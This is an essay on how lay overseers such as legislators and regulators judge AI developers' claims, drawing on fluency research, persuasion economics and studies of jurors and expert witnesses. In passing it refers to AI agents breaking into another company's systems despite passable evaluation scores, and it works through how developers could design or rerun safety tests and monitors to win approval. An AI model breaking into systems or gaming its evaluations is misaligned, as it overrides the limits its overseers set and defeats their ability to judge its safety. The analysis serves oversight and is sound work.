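Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, tested whether the effect also occurs when people already have an opinion. They recruited 43 German students who firmly believed that humans cause climate change. Each student read four short texts. Two attributed climate change to human causes, such as methane emissions, and two to natural causes, such as the sun. In each pair, one text was easy to understand and the other was difficult. The table gives the students' average ratings afterwards, on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high).

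| | Human cause, easy | Human cause, difficult | Natural cause, easy | Natural cause, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the claim | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Credibility of the author | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |
| Confidence in own judgement | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Wish to rely on an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |

When the text fitted their beliefs, the easy version raised students' confidence by about a point and lowered their wish for an expert by about as much. Each change is a little over half a standard deviation (the usual spread of answers), which psychologists would call a medium-sized effect. The paper's text sometimes reverses the result about wanting an expert, but its table and discussion match these figures. When the text contradicted their beliefs, the easy version made no reliable difference. The sample is small, and the evidence that prior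 belief matters is borderline for agreement.

If the pattern holds for AI, a developer's easy account would mostly affect the committee members who were already inclined to believe it. But Scharrer and colleagues describe an earlier study in which simple wording made people more favourable to policies that fitted their politics and more hostile to policies that opposed them. Simple wording may therefore harden views on both sides when the question is about values as well as facts.

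Few students realised that ease had influenced them. Only 14% mentioned the text's ease when explaining their view of the easy text that fitted their beliefs, whereas 35% mentioned difficulty after reading the hard one. As with the crime metaphors, asking people what persuaded them wouldn't have revealed the effect.

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce people's tendency to find easy texts more persuasive than difficult ones. Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, report that telling readers a topic is complex or disputed has reduced this effect without removing it. Labels warning that fact-checkers dispute a text made readers more sceptical and keener to ask an expert, but they still found easy texts more persuasive. Salzmann and colleagues tested a four-and-a-half-minute video that explained the bias and how to counter it.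 They then showed 179 students animated summaries of psychology studies, some in plain language and some in academic language. Students found the plain summaries more credible and felt better able to evaluate the studies, and the video made no difference.

### Explanations that only feel satisfying

Irrelevant details can also make an explanation more appealing. In 2008 Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings. The bad ones were circular, and some explanations of each kind also contained irrelevant neuroscience. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people without advanced training preferred the explanations that included the neuroscience.

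Later results are mixed. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes a classroom version of the experiment in which students gave the highest ratings to good explanations without neuroscience. The evidence is weaker for a related claim, that pictures of brains make an argument more convincing. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* reports that two reviews and several other studies failed to confirm it.

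The neuroscience experiments seem to conflict with Scharrer's, where technical terms made texts less persuasive. The results may differ because her difficult texts used jargon for the main argument, so readers couldn't follow it, whereas Weisberg's participants could follow the explanation and took the jargon as extra support. If so, a plain account with a few technical terms might persuade people more than a fully plain or fully technical one, though none of these experiments tested that.

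People also like explanations that add an empty label to whatever needs explaining. AI developers and their critics can use "misalignment" as such a label. "The agent broke into the system because it was misaligned" means little more than that its developers didn't intend it to do so. A legislator could easily leave a hearing thinking that misalignment caused the break-in.

In 2002 Rozenblit and Keil showed that people can feel they understand something much better than they do. They asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write a step-by-step account of how each one works. After trying, people lowered their ratings. They overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of plain facts, such as the names of capital cities. Officials who have heard a fluent two-minute account of how a model learns to refuse harmful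 requests probably overrate their understanding in the same way, and they don't have to write out their own explanation at a hearing.

### From students to officials with staff

Increased confidence is the best supported of the three effects. According to Salzmann and colleagues' review, researchers have found it with texts on medicine, climate policy, technology and education, among students and the general public. Beliefs also change, but how much depends on the technique. Easy wording changes agreement by a fair amount, a single metaphor changes it a little, and human-like descriptions of AI hardly change it.

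The evidence is less consistent on whether easy explanations make readers less likely to check what they read. Scharrer's readers wanted an expert less after an easy text. But Salzmann's students were equally interested in the full paper and related videos whether they had read a plain summary or an academic one. Readers in an earlier study wanted the full paper more after a plain summary. Wanting to read more is different from wanting a second opinion, though, because a regulator who enjoys a developer's summary may well ask for a longer report from the same company.

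All of these studies recorded what people said they would do rather than what they did, and almost all the participants were students or paid online volunteers with nothing at stake. The closest thing to evidence about officials is one study in Salzmann and colleagues' review, in which professional practitioners read about educational research. They too became more confident and less inclined to consult an expert after reading easy texts, which suggests that professional experience doesn't protect people from this effect outside their own field.

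Officials have advantages that the participants lacked. They have more time, they can question the speaker and ask their staff, and they often hear from the developer's opponents, who will offer competing metaphors. Asking staff should help most with false beliefs, because someone who knows the subject can point out that a comparison is wrong. It helps less with overconfidence, because an official who feels sure may never ask, and staff who are lay people themselves will find the same easy account just as convincing.

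These findings don't make an easy explanation suspect. Scharrer's easy texts made the same claims as her difficult ones, so a developer who simplifies honestly and accurately will raise an overseer's confidence as much as one who simplifies just to persuade.

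## What can an overseer infer from a speaker who wants a particular decision?

An overseer can reason from what the developer stands to gain, because they can't rely on how convincing an explanation feels. Economists have studied situations since the early 1980s in which a speaker knows more than a listener and cares what the listener decides. Most of their theories assume that the speaker is self-interested and that the listener knows what the speaker wants and reasons perfectly. An overseer can use these theories without assuming bad motives at any particular company, since they show how much a listener can infer from a statement when nobody can rule out self-interest.

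### Claims that nobody can check

Suppose a developer knows how risky its new AI model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and a regulator has to decide how strictly to monitor it, on the same scale. The regulator wants the strictness to match the risk. The developer agrees that riskier models need stricter monitoring, but always wants the strictness set 10 points below the risk. The regulator can't check what the developer says, and initially considers every level of risk equally likely.

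If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would report 10 points too low. A regulator who expected this would add 10, the developer would then subtract 20, and the figures would soon be meaningless. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the speaker can, in effect, credibly report only a rough range in which the truth lies.

In this example there are at most two categories, "low risk" and "high risk". A regulator who hears one of them sets the strictness at the middle of its range. If the categories meet at *a*, the midpoints are *a*/2 and (*a* + 100)/2. A developer whose model sits exactly at *a* must be indifferent between them, so the strictness it wants, *a* − 10, lies halfway between the two:

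$$a - 10 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{2} + \frac{a+100}{2}\right), \qquad \text{so } a = 70$$

"Low risk" therefore covers everything from 0 to 70, and "high risk" only 70 to 100. The reassuring label is vaguer because the developer is more eager to use it. If the two sides were only 1 point apart, the developer could credibly distinguish up to seven categories. At 5 points there could be up to three, and at 25 points or more the regulator would learn nothing from what the developer said.

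How much an overseer can infer from a developer's claim depends on how far their interests diverge on the decision at hand. For the same company, this can differ a lot from one decision to the next. A developer and a regulator both want to keep thieves from stealing a model's weights, so the developer's unverified warning about theft is probably worth hearing, but its unverified assurance that the model needs no licence is worth much less.

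Laboratory experiments broadly support the theory. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2010) found, as earlier researchers had, that speakers conveyed more information when their interests were closer to the listener's. They also found that speakers were more honest than the theory predicts and that listeners trusted them too much.

### Silence about something the developer could prove

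Suppose the developer has a safety score from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). It can withhold the score but can't lie about it, because the regulator can verify any figure it gives. If the regulator assumed that silent developers averaged 50, every developer with a higher score would publish. The silent ones would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. Whenever only developers below some score *t* stay silent, their average is *t*/2, so those just under *t* would do better to publish. This continues until only developers with a score of zero stay silent.

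This line of work began in 1981 with Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* and Sanford Grossman's paper on warranties. Its conclusion is that a rational listener treats silence as the worst possible news, so the speaker gains nothing by staying silent.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which speakers disclosed good information and withheld bad information, and many listeners weren't suspicious enough when information was withheld. On average, speakers predicted listeners' reactions accurately, and those who expected listeners to be lenient withheld more. Listeners kept making this mistake when they didn't get repeated feedback. Legislators are usually in the same position, because they seldom find out what a witness left out.

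The argument also requires the regulator to know that the developer has a score. Suppose only half of developers ran the test, and the others can't prove that they didn't. The silent group then contains everyone who skipped the test, with an average of 50, plus everyone who ran it and scored below the cut-off *t*:

$$t = \frac{50 + \frac{t}{100}\cdot\frac{t}{2}}{1 + \frac{t}{100}}, \qquad \text{so } t \approx 41$$

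If developers who score under 41 stay silent, even a perfectly rational regulator can't tell them from developers who never ran the test, and will treat them as if they had scored 41. A law requiring every developer to run the test would prevent this, even without requiring them to publish the result, provided regulators were suspicious enough of silence.

An overseer can't treat every omission as bad news, though. A two-page letter leaves out almost everything, mostly for lack of space. An omission is the strongest evidence of bad news when the overseer has asked a specific question that the developer could easily answer and prove. OpenAI's failure to send Casar the logs he asked for was some evidence that the logs were embarrassing. But a company might also withhold logs to protect trade secrets or security, so a refusal to give a single harmless-looking number would have been stronger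 evidence.

### A test designed to win approval

A speaker who has to publish every result truthfully can still get the decision they want more often by choosing which test to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge, and the same numbers work for a developer and a regulator. Suppose the regulator thinks a new model has a 30% chance of being safe and will approve it if that chance reaches 50%. The regulator would approve nothing without a test, and 30 out of 100 such models with a perfect one.

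The developer instead designs a test that safe models always pass and unsafe models pass three times in seven. Out of 100 models, all 30 safe ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model which passed is safe is

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \frac{3}{7}} = 0.5$$

The regulator approves 60 models, half of which are unsafe. The regulator knows how the test works and why the developer chose it, and nobody has told them anything false, but they still have no reason to refuse approval.

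The test doesn't help the regulator make more correct decisions. Following it leads to the right decision for 70 of 100 models (30 approvals and 40 rejections), but so would rejecting all 100. The developer can truthfully say that no safe model has ever failed the test, but the regulator also needs to know how often unsafe models pass.

A regulator who commits to a higher standard gets a more informative test. If a system has probability *p* of being safe before the test, and the regulator approves only when that probability reaches a higher threshold *c*, the developer can win approval at most *p*/*c* of the time. Raising *c* lowers this maximum, and the developer has to make the test more informative to reach it.

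| Standard for approval | Models approved out of 100 | Unsafe models among them | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| 90% | 33 | 3 | 97 |

The regulator has to keep to the standard afterwards, because a developer that expects it to relent and accept a 50% chance will go back to the weaker test.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the speaker can't hide or distort the result. They think this is reasonable for drug trials, because companies submit the design to the US Food and Drug Administration beforehand. An AI developer that doesn't have to register its evaluations could run the same evaluation three times and report only the best result. If the runs were independent, an unsafe model would pass at least once about 81% of the time (1 − (4/7)³). A regulator who thought there had been only one run would approve 87 models out of 100,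 57 of them unsafe.

Outside testers help only if they are independent enough of the developer. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses an institution whose reports the interested party can sometimes dictate. In the example here, even a perfect test would no longer justify approval if the developer could dictate more than three in seven of the results.

### The same facts with a better story

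A developer can also persuade a regulator by explaining facts the regulator already has, without adding new ones. Suppose an AI agent takes a monthly test of whether it stays within its permissions. It fails in January and February and passes from March to June. The regulator assumes that the agent has a fixed chance of passing, and starts by treating every chance from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The standard formula adds one to the number of passes and two to the number of tests, which gives a (4 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 62.5% chance of passing in July.

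The developer then says, "We changed the training in March, so only the last four results count." Counting only those results raises the forecast to (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83%. If the regulator requires 75% to lift a restriction, the explanation is enough to get it lifted.

It also fits the record better. Write *θ* for the chance of passing. The probability of this exact sequence of results is

$$\int_0^1 \theta^4(1-\theta)^2\,d\theta = \frac{1}{105} \quad \text{if the chance is fixed}$$

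$$\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^2\,d\theta \times \int_0^1 \theta^4\,d\theta = \frac{1}{15} \quad \text{if it changed in March}$$

so the developer's story makes the record seven times as likely. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, assume that people adopt whichever explanation on offer makes the known facts most likely. In their own example, an entrepreneur has two failures followed by three successes. "This time is different" raises an investor's forecast from 57% to 80%, and it beats the fixed-chance explanation even when the fixed chance is the truth.

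The developer's story may well be true, since companies do fix things, but the developer could pick March after seeing the results. If it had said in advance only that the chance would change at some point in the six months, the record would be about 2.6 times as likely as under a fixed chance, not seven times. That still mildly supports a change, but a training log dated March would be much better evidence.

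Schwartzstein and Sunderam use *Good to Great* as a cautionary example. The business bestseller's author picked 11 companies that had beaten the stock market for 15 years and explained what had made them great. At the time, the theory that the companies had changed explained their returns eight times better than the theory that they hadn't. Over nearly 20 more years, the companies did slightly worse than the market, and the first theory lost its advantage.

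An explanation can raise a listener's estimate that a conclusion is true to at most their starting estimate divided by how likely they had thought the facts were. Suppose an investor thinks that 20% of funds are good and that a fund had a 35% chance of high returns last year. If the fund did have high returns, nothing a broker says can raise the investor's estimate that it is good above 20/35, or 57%. Surprising facts therefore leave the most room for persuasion. Few people expected OpenAI's agents to break into another company, so almost any account of why they did it could shift beliefs more than an explanation of a routine test result could. Extra data reduces that room only if everyone interprets it the same way, because otherwise it gives the speaker more patterns to choose from.

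### When an opponent helps

If a developer keeps quiet about a score of 20, a critic who knows the score and wants stricter rules will publish it, so the regulator doesn't need to work out what the developer's silence means. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) argues that when claims are provable, competition between informed speakers with opposed interests can reveal the truth even to an unsophisticated listener.

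But the critic has to know the score, and critics of AI developers usually have less access than METR had in July. Rival developers know more, but two companies that both want light regulation have little reason to expose a weakness they share.

Competition can also improve the choice of test. In the 30% example, each of the 60 models that passed the developer's test has exactly a 50% chance of being safe. If a critic examined them further and proved just one safe, the other 59 would include 29 safe models and 30 unsafe ones, and the regulator would reject them all. A developer who expected this would have to choose a test that left the critic nothing to add.

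If the critic can't run tests, the developer still gets 60 approvals. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) likewise finds that the effect of competition is ambiguous in general and depends on which tests each side can choose. Their 2016 paper, *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, shows that more competition tends to reveal more information when every side can choose any test, including one tied to its rivals' results. A 2021 laboratory experiment, also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, found that two speakers revealed more than one and that listeners earned more as a result, but the speakers still held back some information.

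These results concern facts, but competing explanations of known facts can cancel each other out. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that the winning explanation tends to be one that makes the record look inevitable, which gives nobody a reason to change their mind. In their extreme case, where all the evidence is open to interpretation, a jury that hears both sides reaches the verdict it would have reached without any evidence. An honest expert is at a disadvantage in such a contest, because an explanation that attributes part of the record to noise rarely fits it as well as a tidy story does. Experiments on debate, in which two informed advocates argue for opposite answers before a non-expert judge, show how such contests go in practice.

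An overseer with several questions can sometimes rely on different speakers for different ones. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that two or more speakers can reveal everything when the problem has several dimensions, even if nobody can check their claims. The listener relies on each speaker only in the direction where their interests match. For example, an overseer might be able to trust a developer on which of two equally expensive safeguards works better, but not on whether the developer needs any safeguards.

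### Who else is listening

Developers often talk to overseers, investors and customers at the same time. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, asked how a second audience changes what the first can believe when nobody can check the claims.

Suppose a developer knows whether its new model is powerful or weak. It wants investors to think the model is powerful and a regulator to think it is weak, since a powerful model would bring stricter rules. The table shows what the developer gains or loses by claiming that the model is powerful rather than weak. The investors' reaction is worth less to the developer when the model is weak, because they will soon find out that it is.

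| | Investors' reaction | Regulator's reaction | Total if both hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is powerful | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| The model is weak | +1 | −2 | −1 |

In separate private meetings, the developer always tells investors that the model is powerful and the regulator that it is weak, so neither audience learns anything. In public, the developer does best by telling the truth whether the model is powerful or weak, so both audiences can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. It depends on the payoffs. If the developer gained as much from fooling investors as from convincing them truthfully, the total would have the same sign in both rows, and the developer would make the same claim whatever the truth.

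Adding a second audience can also stop a speaker from being honest, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. A developer might tell a regulator about a security flaw because the regulator can help contain it. If customers are listening too, and admitting the flaw would cost more in lost sales than the regulator's help is worth, the developer will deny the flaw in public and the regulator will learn nothing. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of reference letters, which may be less honest when the candidate will read them.

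California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, which could make them more or less candid than public reports. Secrecy makes a developer more candid if it would be honest with the agency in private but fears its customers' reaction, and less candid if investors or customers would have kept it honest.

In Farrell and Gibbons's theory, a developer with reason to be honest with each audience separately will also be honest with both together. McLean's *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (2008) shows that this can fail when there are three possible truths instead of two.

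Battaglini and Makarov tested the two-audience theory on 48 Princeton students. In ten comparisons between private and public versions of a game, speakers changed their behaviour as predicted in all ten and listeners in eight. The listeners seemed to think mostly about their own relationship with the speaker and partly forgot that somebody else was listening, though they improved with practice. An official at a hearing could easily make the same mistake. One way to guard against it is to compare what a developer tells different audiences.

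### What these theories take for granted

Nearly all of these theories assume that the listener knows what the speaker wants. An AI developer could exaggerate danger to make its product sound powerful, or to win rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow, even though a regulator may assume that it always plays danger down. A regulator that doesn't know whether a developer wants to exaggerate danger or play it down can't tell which of the developer's claims to discount.

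The theories about unverifiable claims and silence also assume that the speaker knows the truth. Before OpenAI realised that its own agents were behind the July attack, anyone who read its silence as concealment would have been wrong about its motives. They might still have been right to refuse approval, because a developer that doesn't know what its agents are doing is also a risk.

The test example needs numbers that nobody has. No regulator can say that 30% of models like this one are safe, or that unsafe ones pass three times in seven, because there is no large collection of models that everyone agrees are safe or unsafe. The July agents' apparently reasonable evaluation scores suggest that the pass rate for unsafe models isn't close to zero. The regulator can ask the developer to estimate that rate, for instance by deliberately training models to misbehave and running the test on them.

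"Verifiable" also guarantees less in plain English than in the theory, because an inspector could confirm every word of a half-truth. The argument about silence holds for a question with a definite answer, such as how many customers of any kind can still use a faulty feature.

Farrell and Gibbons deliberately leave out reputation, which might make a speaker tell the truth against its short-term interest. AI developers deal with the same agencies and committees year after year, so they have more reason to be honest than a speaker who addresses an audience only once, but only if somebody eventually finds out whether they told the truth.

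## How well do jurors and judges evaluate expert testimony?

In an American trial, each side usually hires its own expert, and jurors without the expert's training decide whom to believe. Psychologists have studied how well jurors do this, mostly with mock jurors, who read or watch an invented trial and then give a verdict. Jurors can't check the science, just as lay overseers can't check an AI developer's claims, so jurors' mistakes are a fair guide to overseers' mistakes, although courts give jurors much more help.

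### Judging the speaker or the explanation

In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed mock jurors a videotaped trial in which two scientists testified about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs could have made someone ill. They varied the complexity of the testimony and the strength of the expert's credentials. Jurors found a highly qualified expert more persuasive only when the testimony was very complex. When they could follow the testimony, they relied mainly on its content.

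This supports using plain language, since a listener lost in jargon will fall back on the speaker's job title. But people who can follow an explanation may still judge it by how satisfying it feels. In *The Message or the Messenger*, Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025) ran three experiments with 1,853 mock jurors, who read a case modelled on a real murder. An expert testified that DNA on the victim's car door handle came from the defendant. In the first experiment, jurors thought an expert with a doctorate knew more than one with a bachelor's degree, but the degree had no reliable effect on their verdicts. Their satisfaction with the explanation did predict verdicts, and each extra point on a seven-point scale was associated with nearly twice the odds of voting guilty.

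Those jurors gave their verdicts before rating the explanation, so some may have liked it because they had already sided with the expert. Across all three experiments, though, only satisfaction with the explanation consistently predicted how expert the witness seemed and, through that, the verdict. In the first experiment, all jurors read the same explanation of the DNA evidence, so those who found it more satisfying were not responding to a more accurate account.

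A good analogy might make an explanation more satisfying, but no experiment seems to have tested analogies in forensic testimony. Spellman, in *Communicating Forensic Evidence*, proposes analogy as one of four ways to help jurors reach the right conclusion without teaching them statistics. In the closest test, *Can science comics aid lay audiences’ comprehension of forensic science?*, Baxter, Ridgway and colleagues found that comics seemed to help people understand the evidence in a mock trial. According to Criminal Legal News' *Can Comics Help Juries Understand Complex DNA Evidence?*, 106 people took part, and the expert in the trial said that the defendant's DNA was on a light switch in the victim's home. A comic that helps people understand sound evidence could presumably make misleading evidence easier to accept too.

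### Do jurors notice bad research?

Jurors who pay attention to the content of expert testimony still have to notice when it is bad. Researchers often test this with three flaws in study design. A study without a control group has nothing to compare its results with, as when a developer reports that few harmful answers got past a new filter but never tried the same requests without the filter. In a confounded study, the groups also differ in a way that isn't being tested but could explain the result. Experimenter bias can arise when the people running a study know what result is expected.

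McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez tested in 2009 whether jurors could recognise these flaws. In a later review of her field's work, published in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera writes that jurors missed all three. Participants did slightly better in a similar experiment, *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010). Its 223 participants read about a child sexual abuse case in which a defence expert described his own study of witness memory. They rated a sound version of the study above one without a control group, but no higher than versions with a confound or experimenter bias.

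People who notice that evidence is weak don't always act on it. In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, people eligible for jury service rated testimony based on research above testimony based on clinical intuition, but their verdicts didn't consistently reflect the difference. In another experiment, *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, the quality of research had no effect on judgements of guilt. The researchers warn against reading much into that result, because participants saw only short case summaries, heard no opposing arguments and couldn't discuss the cases with anyone.

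Jurors can also misjudge numerical evidence. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the defendant left it than if someone else did. Mock jurors found ratios of 450 and 495,000 about equally incriminating, according to the National Association of Science Writers' *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*. A legislator could just as easily think of failure rates of one in a thousand and one in a million as "very rare" and treat them alike.

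*Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) describes another common mistake, the prosecutor's fallacy. If 1% of people would match the DNA from a crime scene, jurors tend to conclude that a defendant who matches is 99% likely to be guilty. An overseer could make the same mistake about a system that monitors AI agents. Suppose the monitor catches every harmful session but also flags 1% of harmless ones, and that 100 out of 100,000 sessions are harmful. It would flag all 100 harmful sessions and 999 harmless ones, so only about 9% of flagged sessions would be harmful. A developer could truthfully say that the monitor wrongly flags only 1% of harmless sessions, and many listeners would conclude that nearly every flagged session was harmful.

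### Are judges any better?

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal trial judges to keep unreliable science away from juries. It suggested they ask whether an expert's theory is falsifiable (whether some result could show it to be wrong), whether other scientists have reviewed it and generally accept it, and how often the method gives a wrong answer.

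Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges by telephone. Only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rates. Judges might do better in a real case, with written arguments from both sides, but experiments that gave judges a case to decide weren't much more encouraging. Kovera and McAuliff asked judges whether they would admit a psychologist's testimony in a sexual harassment case, and the quality of the psychologist's study made no difference to their answers. In a later experiment, judges were likely to admit the results of an intelligence test whether or not the test was reliable.

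Training may help judges. CSAFE's *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021) reports a survey of judges who had attended courses at a national training college. On average they underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, but by much less than lay people and lawyers do. Judges with more training said they excluded more evidence. But they may have been more careful to begin with, since careful judges are probably keener on training.

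A judge who asks an expert the right question may still not get a useful answer. *Up to the courts* (Skene, 2018) quotes a judge who asked an expert witness for his error rate. The expert said it was zero, because every defendant he had testified about had been found guilty. He had treated each conviction as proof that he was right, although his testimony may have helped to cause it. A developer who sincerely says that a model has caused no serious incidents could be making a similar mistake if nobody was looking for incidents.

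### Experts who drift towards their client

Experts on opposing sides often disagree in ways that favor whoever is paying them. That could be because lawyers pick experts who already lean their way. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and their colleagues tested whether working for one side can by itself change an expert's opinion.

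*Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which researchers offered experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop in return for agreeing to do paid consulting. For the consulting, 108 experts read the files of the same four sex offenders and scored each offender on two standard measures of risk. The researchers had led some experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others to believe they were working for the defence.

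Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defense. The gap was as large as 0.85 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a large effect. Lawyers' choice of experts can't explain it, because the researchers assigned each expert to a side. The gap was much wider on the more subjective of the two measures, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*.

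Adversarial allegiance is psychologists' term for experts' tendency to favour the side that hired them. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* distinguishes it from deliberately slanted testimony, which would break the profession's ethical rules. Most experts who do this probably don't realise it, since, as Murrie says in Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, "nobody thinks they're the hired gun."

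If working briefly for one side can shift an expert's scores, years of salary and friendships at an AI company can probably shift an engineer's judgement. This bias should have little effect on a count of how many requests a model refused, and more on an opinion about whether the model's written reasoning shows an intention to deceive. An overseer who asks only whether the engineer is honest will miss the bias, because an honest engineer can still be biased.

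### Cross-examination and opposing experts

The Supreme Court expected cross-examination and opposing experts to protect jurors when a judge let bad science through. Cross-examination works only if the lawyer knows what to ask. Kovera and her colleagues gave lawyers the same harassment case, and 95% said they would try to exclude the testimony, whatever the quality of the study. The lawyers also questioned the validity of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones, so a listener could not tell from their objections whether a study was sound.

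Better-informed questions helped jurors recognise a missing control group, but not an unreliable test or one that measured the wrong thing, according to Kovera's review for the Association for Psychological Science. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, had mock jurors listen to two opposing experts, one of whom had much stronger research. All the jurors heard a cross-examination about the experts' credentials, and half also heard questions that exposed the flaws in the weaker expert's research. The extra questions made individual jurors more likely to side with the expert who had the stronger research.

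The questions increased jurors' sensitivity, meaning that they trusted good evidence more and bad evidence less. A safeguard can also produce general scepticism, where people trust all evidence less. To illustrate the difference, suppose an overseer hears 100 expert accounts, half of them sound and half flawed. The overseer judges correctly by believing a sound account or rejecting a flawed one.

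| | Sound accounts believed | Flawed accounts believed | Correct judgements out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 80% | 70% | 55 |
| General scepticism | 50% | 40% | 55 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 20% | 80 |

The sceptical overseer rejects 15 more flawed accounts but also 15 more sound ones, so the number of correct judgements stays the same. Scepticism helps if most accounts are flawed. If 80 of the 100 accounts were flawed, it would raise the number of correct judgements from 40 to 58.

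Opposing experts mostly seem to make people more sceptical. Levett and Kovera (2008) had members of the public read a case in which the defence expert's research was either good or bad. Some also read testimony from an opposing expert, who in one version criticised the first expert's methods. Hans reports that readers could tell good research from bad to some extent, but the opposing expert's testimony didn't make them any better at it. It only made them more sceptical of expert testimony in general, even when the defence expert's research was good. *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (Levett, 2005) reports further studies with the same result.

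Kovera thinks that jurors who hear two experts disagree conclude that the science is unsettled and doubt both experts. Jurors did become more sensitive to flaws in one version, where the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to walk them through the flaws and show why they undermined the conclusion. A critic of an AI developer may therefore help a committee more by working through one example than by listing ten objections.

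Other experiments seem more favourable to opposing experts. Hans describes one in which a defence expert neutralised the prosecution's fingerprint evidence by testifying that the print was too poor to judge, or that it ruled the defendant out. Testimony about the method's error rates was less effective. But neutralising an expert's evidence is only an improvement if that expert was wrong. An experiment has to include both good and bad evidence to show whether jurors became more discerning or just more doubtful.

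### Neutral experts, joint testimony and discussion

Judges who distrust both sides' experts can appoint their own, though American judges rarely do. A court-appointed expert has no client to gradually come to favour, and jurors have less reason to suspect them of saying what they were paid to say. But if nobody else can challenge them, their mistakes will probably go unnoticed. In AI, it is also hard to find someone who knows the technology well and has never worked for a developer, invested in one or campaigned against one.

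Another approach is to hide from experts which side is paying them. RAND studied this for the US National Institute of Justice, and also studied giving experts feedback from a panel of their colleagues. A developer's own staff know who employs them, but an outside specialist could grade transcripts of an AI agent's behaviour without knowing which company made the agent or who commissioned the work.

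Australian courts have tried questioning experts together, a method nicknamed hot-tubbing. Edmond (2009) traces it to judges' worries about partisan experts. The experts meet, write a joint report, testify side by side and question each other, according to a research summary on Grantome. The method doesn't seem to cure the bias. In *Testing the waters*, Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) followed experts from the time a side approached them until they testified, and found that their allegiance was no weaker when they testified together. A joint report could still help an overseer by showing which facts both experts accept.

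Jurors can also help each other understand expert testimony. In *Science in the Jury Box*, 480 people from a jury pool watched a mock trial about a kind of DNA evidence, and they understood the evidence better after discussing it. Hans, who worked on that study, says that jurors with less education gained the most. But the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Enhancing fairness in DNA jury trials* concludes from other research that deliberation is inadequate, and that jurors' education affects their understanding more than deliberation does.

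In Salerno and colleagues' experiment, groups reached the right verdict more often when the jurors who already favoured the stronger expert talked more about the experts' credentials and less about their research. Credentials apparently persuaded the other jurors more easily. A committee member who understands a technical dispute may also have to rely on credentials to persuade colleagues who don't, but a member who has misunderstood the dispute can do the same.

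### Fines and fact-checks

Unlike the experiments above, *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) changed what the experts stood to lose by misleading people. It used maths problems so that the researchers would know which answers were right. Participants had a minute to choose between two answers or leave the problem blank. They gained 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. Before they chose, two other participants who had seen the correct answer each recommended an answer. One of these experts earned money when people got the problem right, and the other when they got it wrong. Everyone knew this, but the people choosing did not know which expert was which.

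In some versions, experts who lied had to pay a fine. In others, the researchers checked the experts' statements either every time or half the time, and replaced false ones with the truth before anyone heard them. In another version, the experts gave reasons and replied to each other's reasons. The table shows estimated average earnings in cents per problem. The less skilled half are those who scored lower on a university entrance test in maths.

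| | Less skilled people | More skilled people | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Two opposed experts | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Experts also give reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| $1 fine for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| $15 fine for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| Researchers always check | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |
| Researchers check half the time | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |

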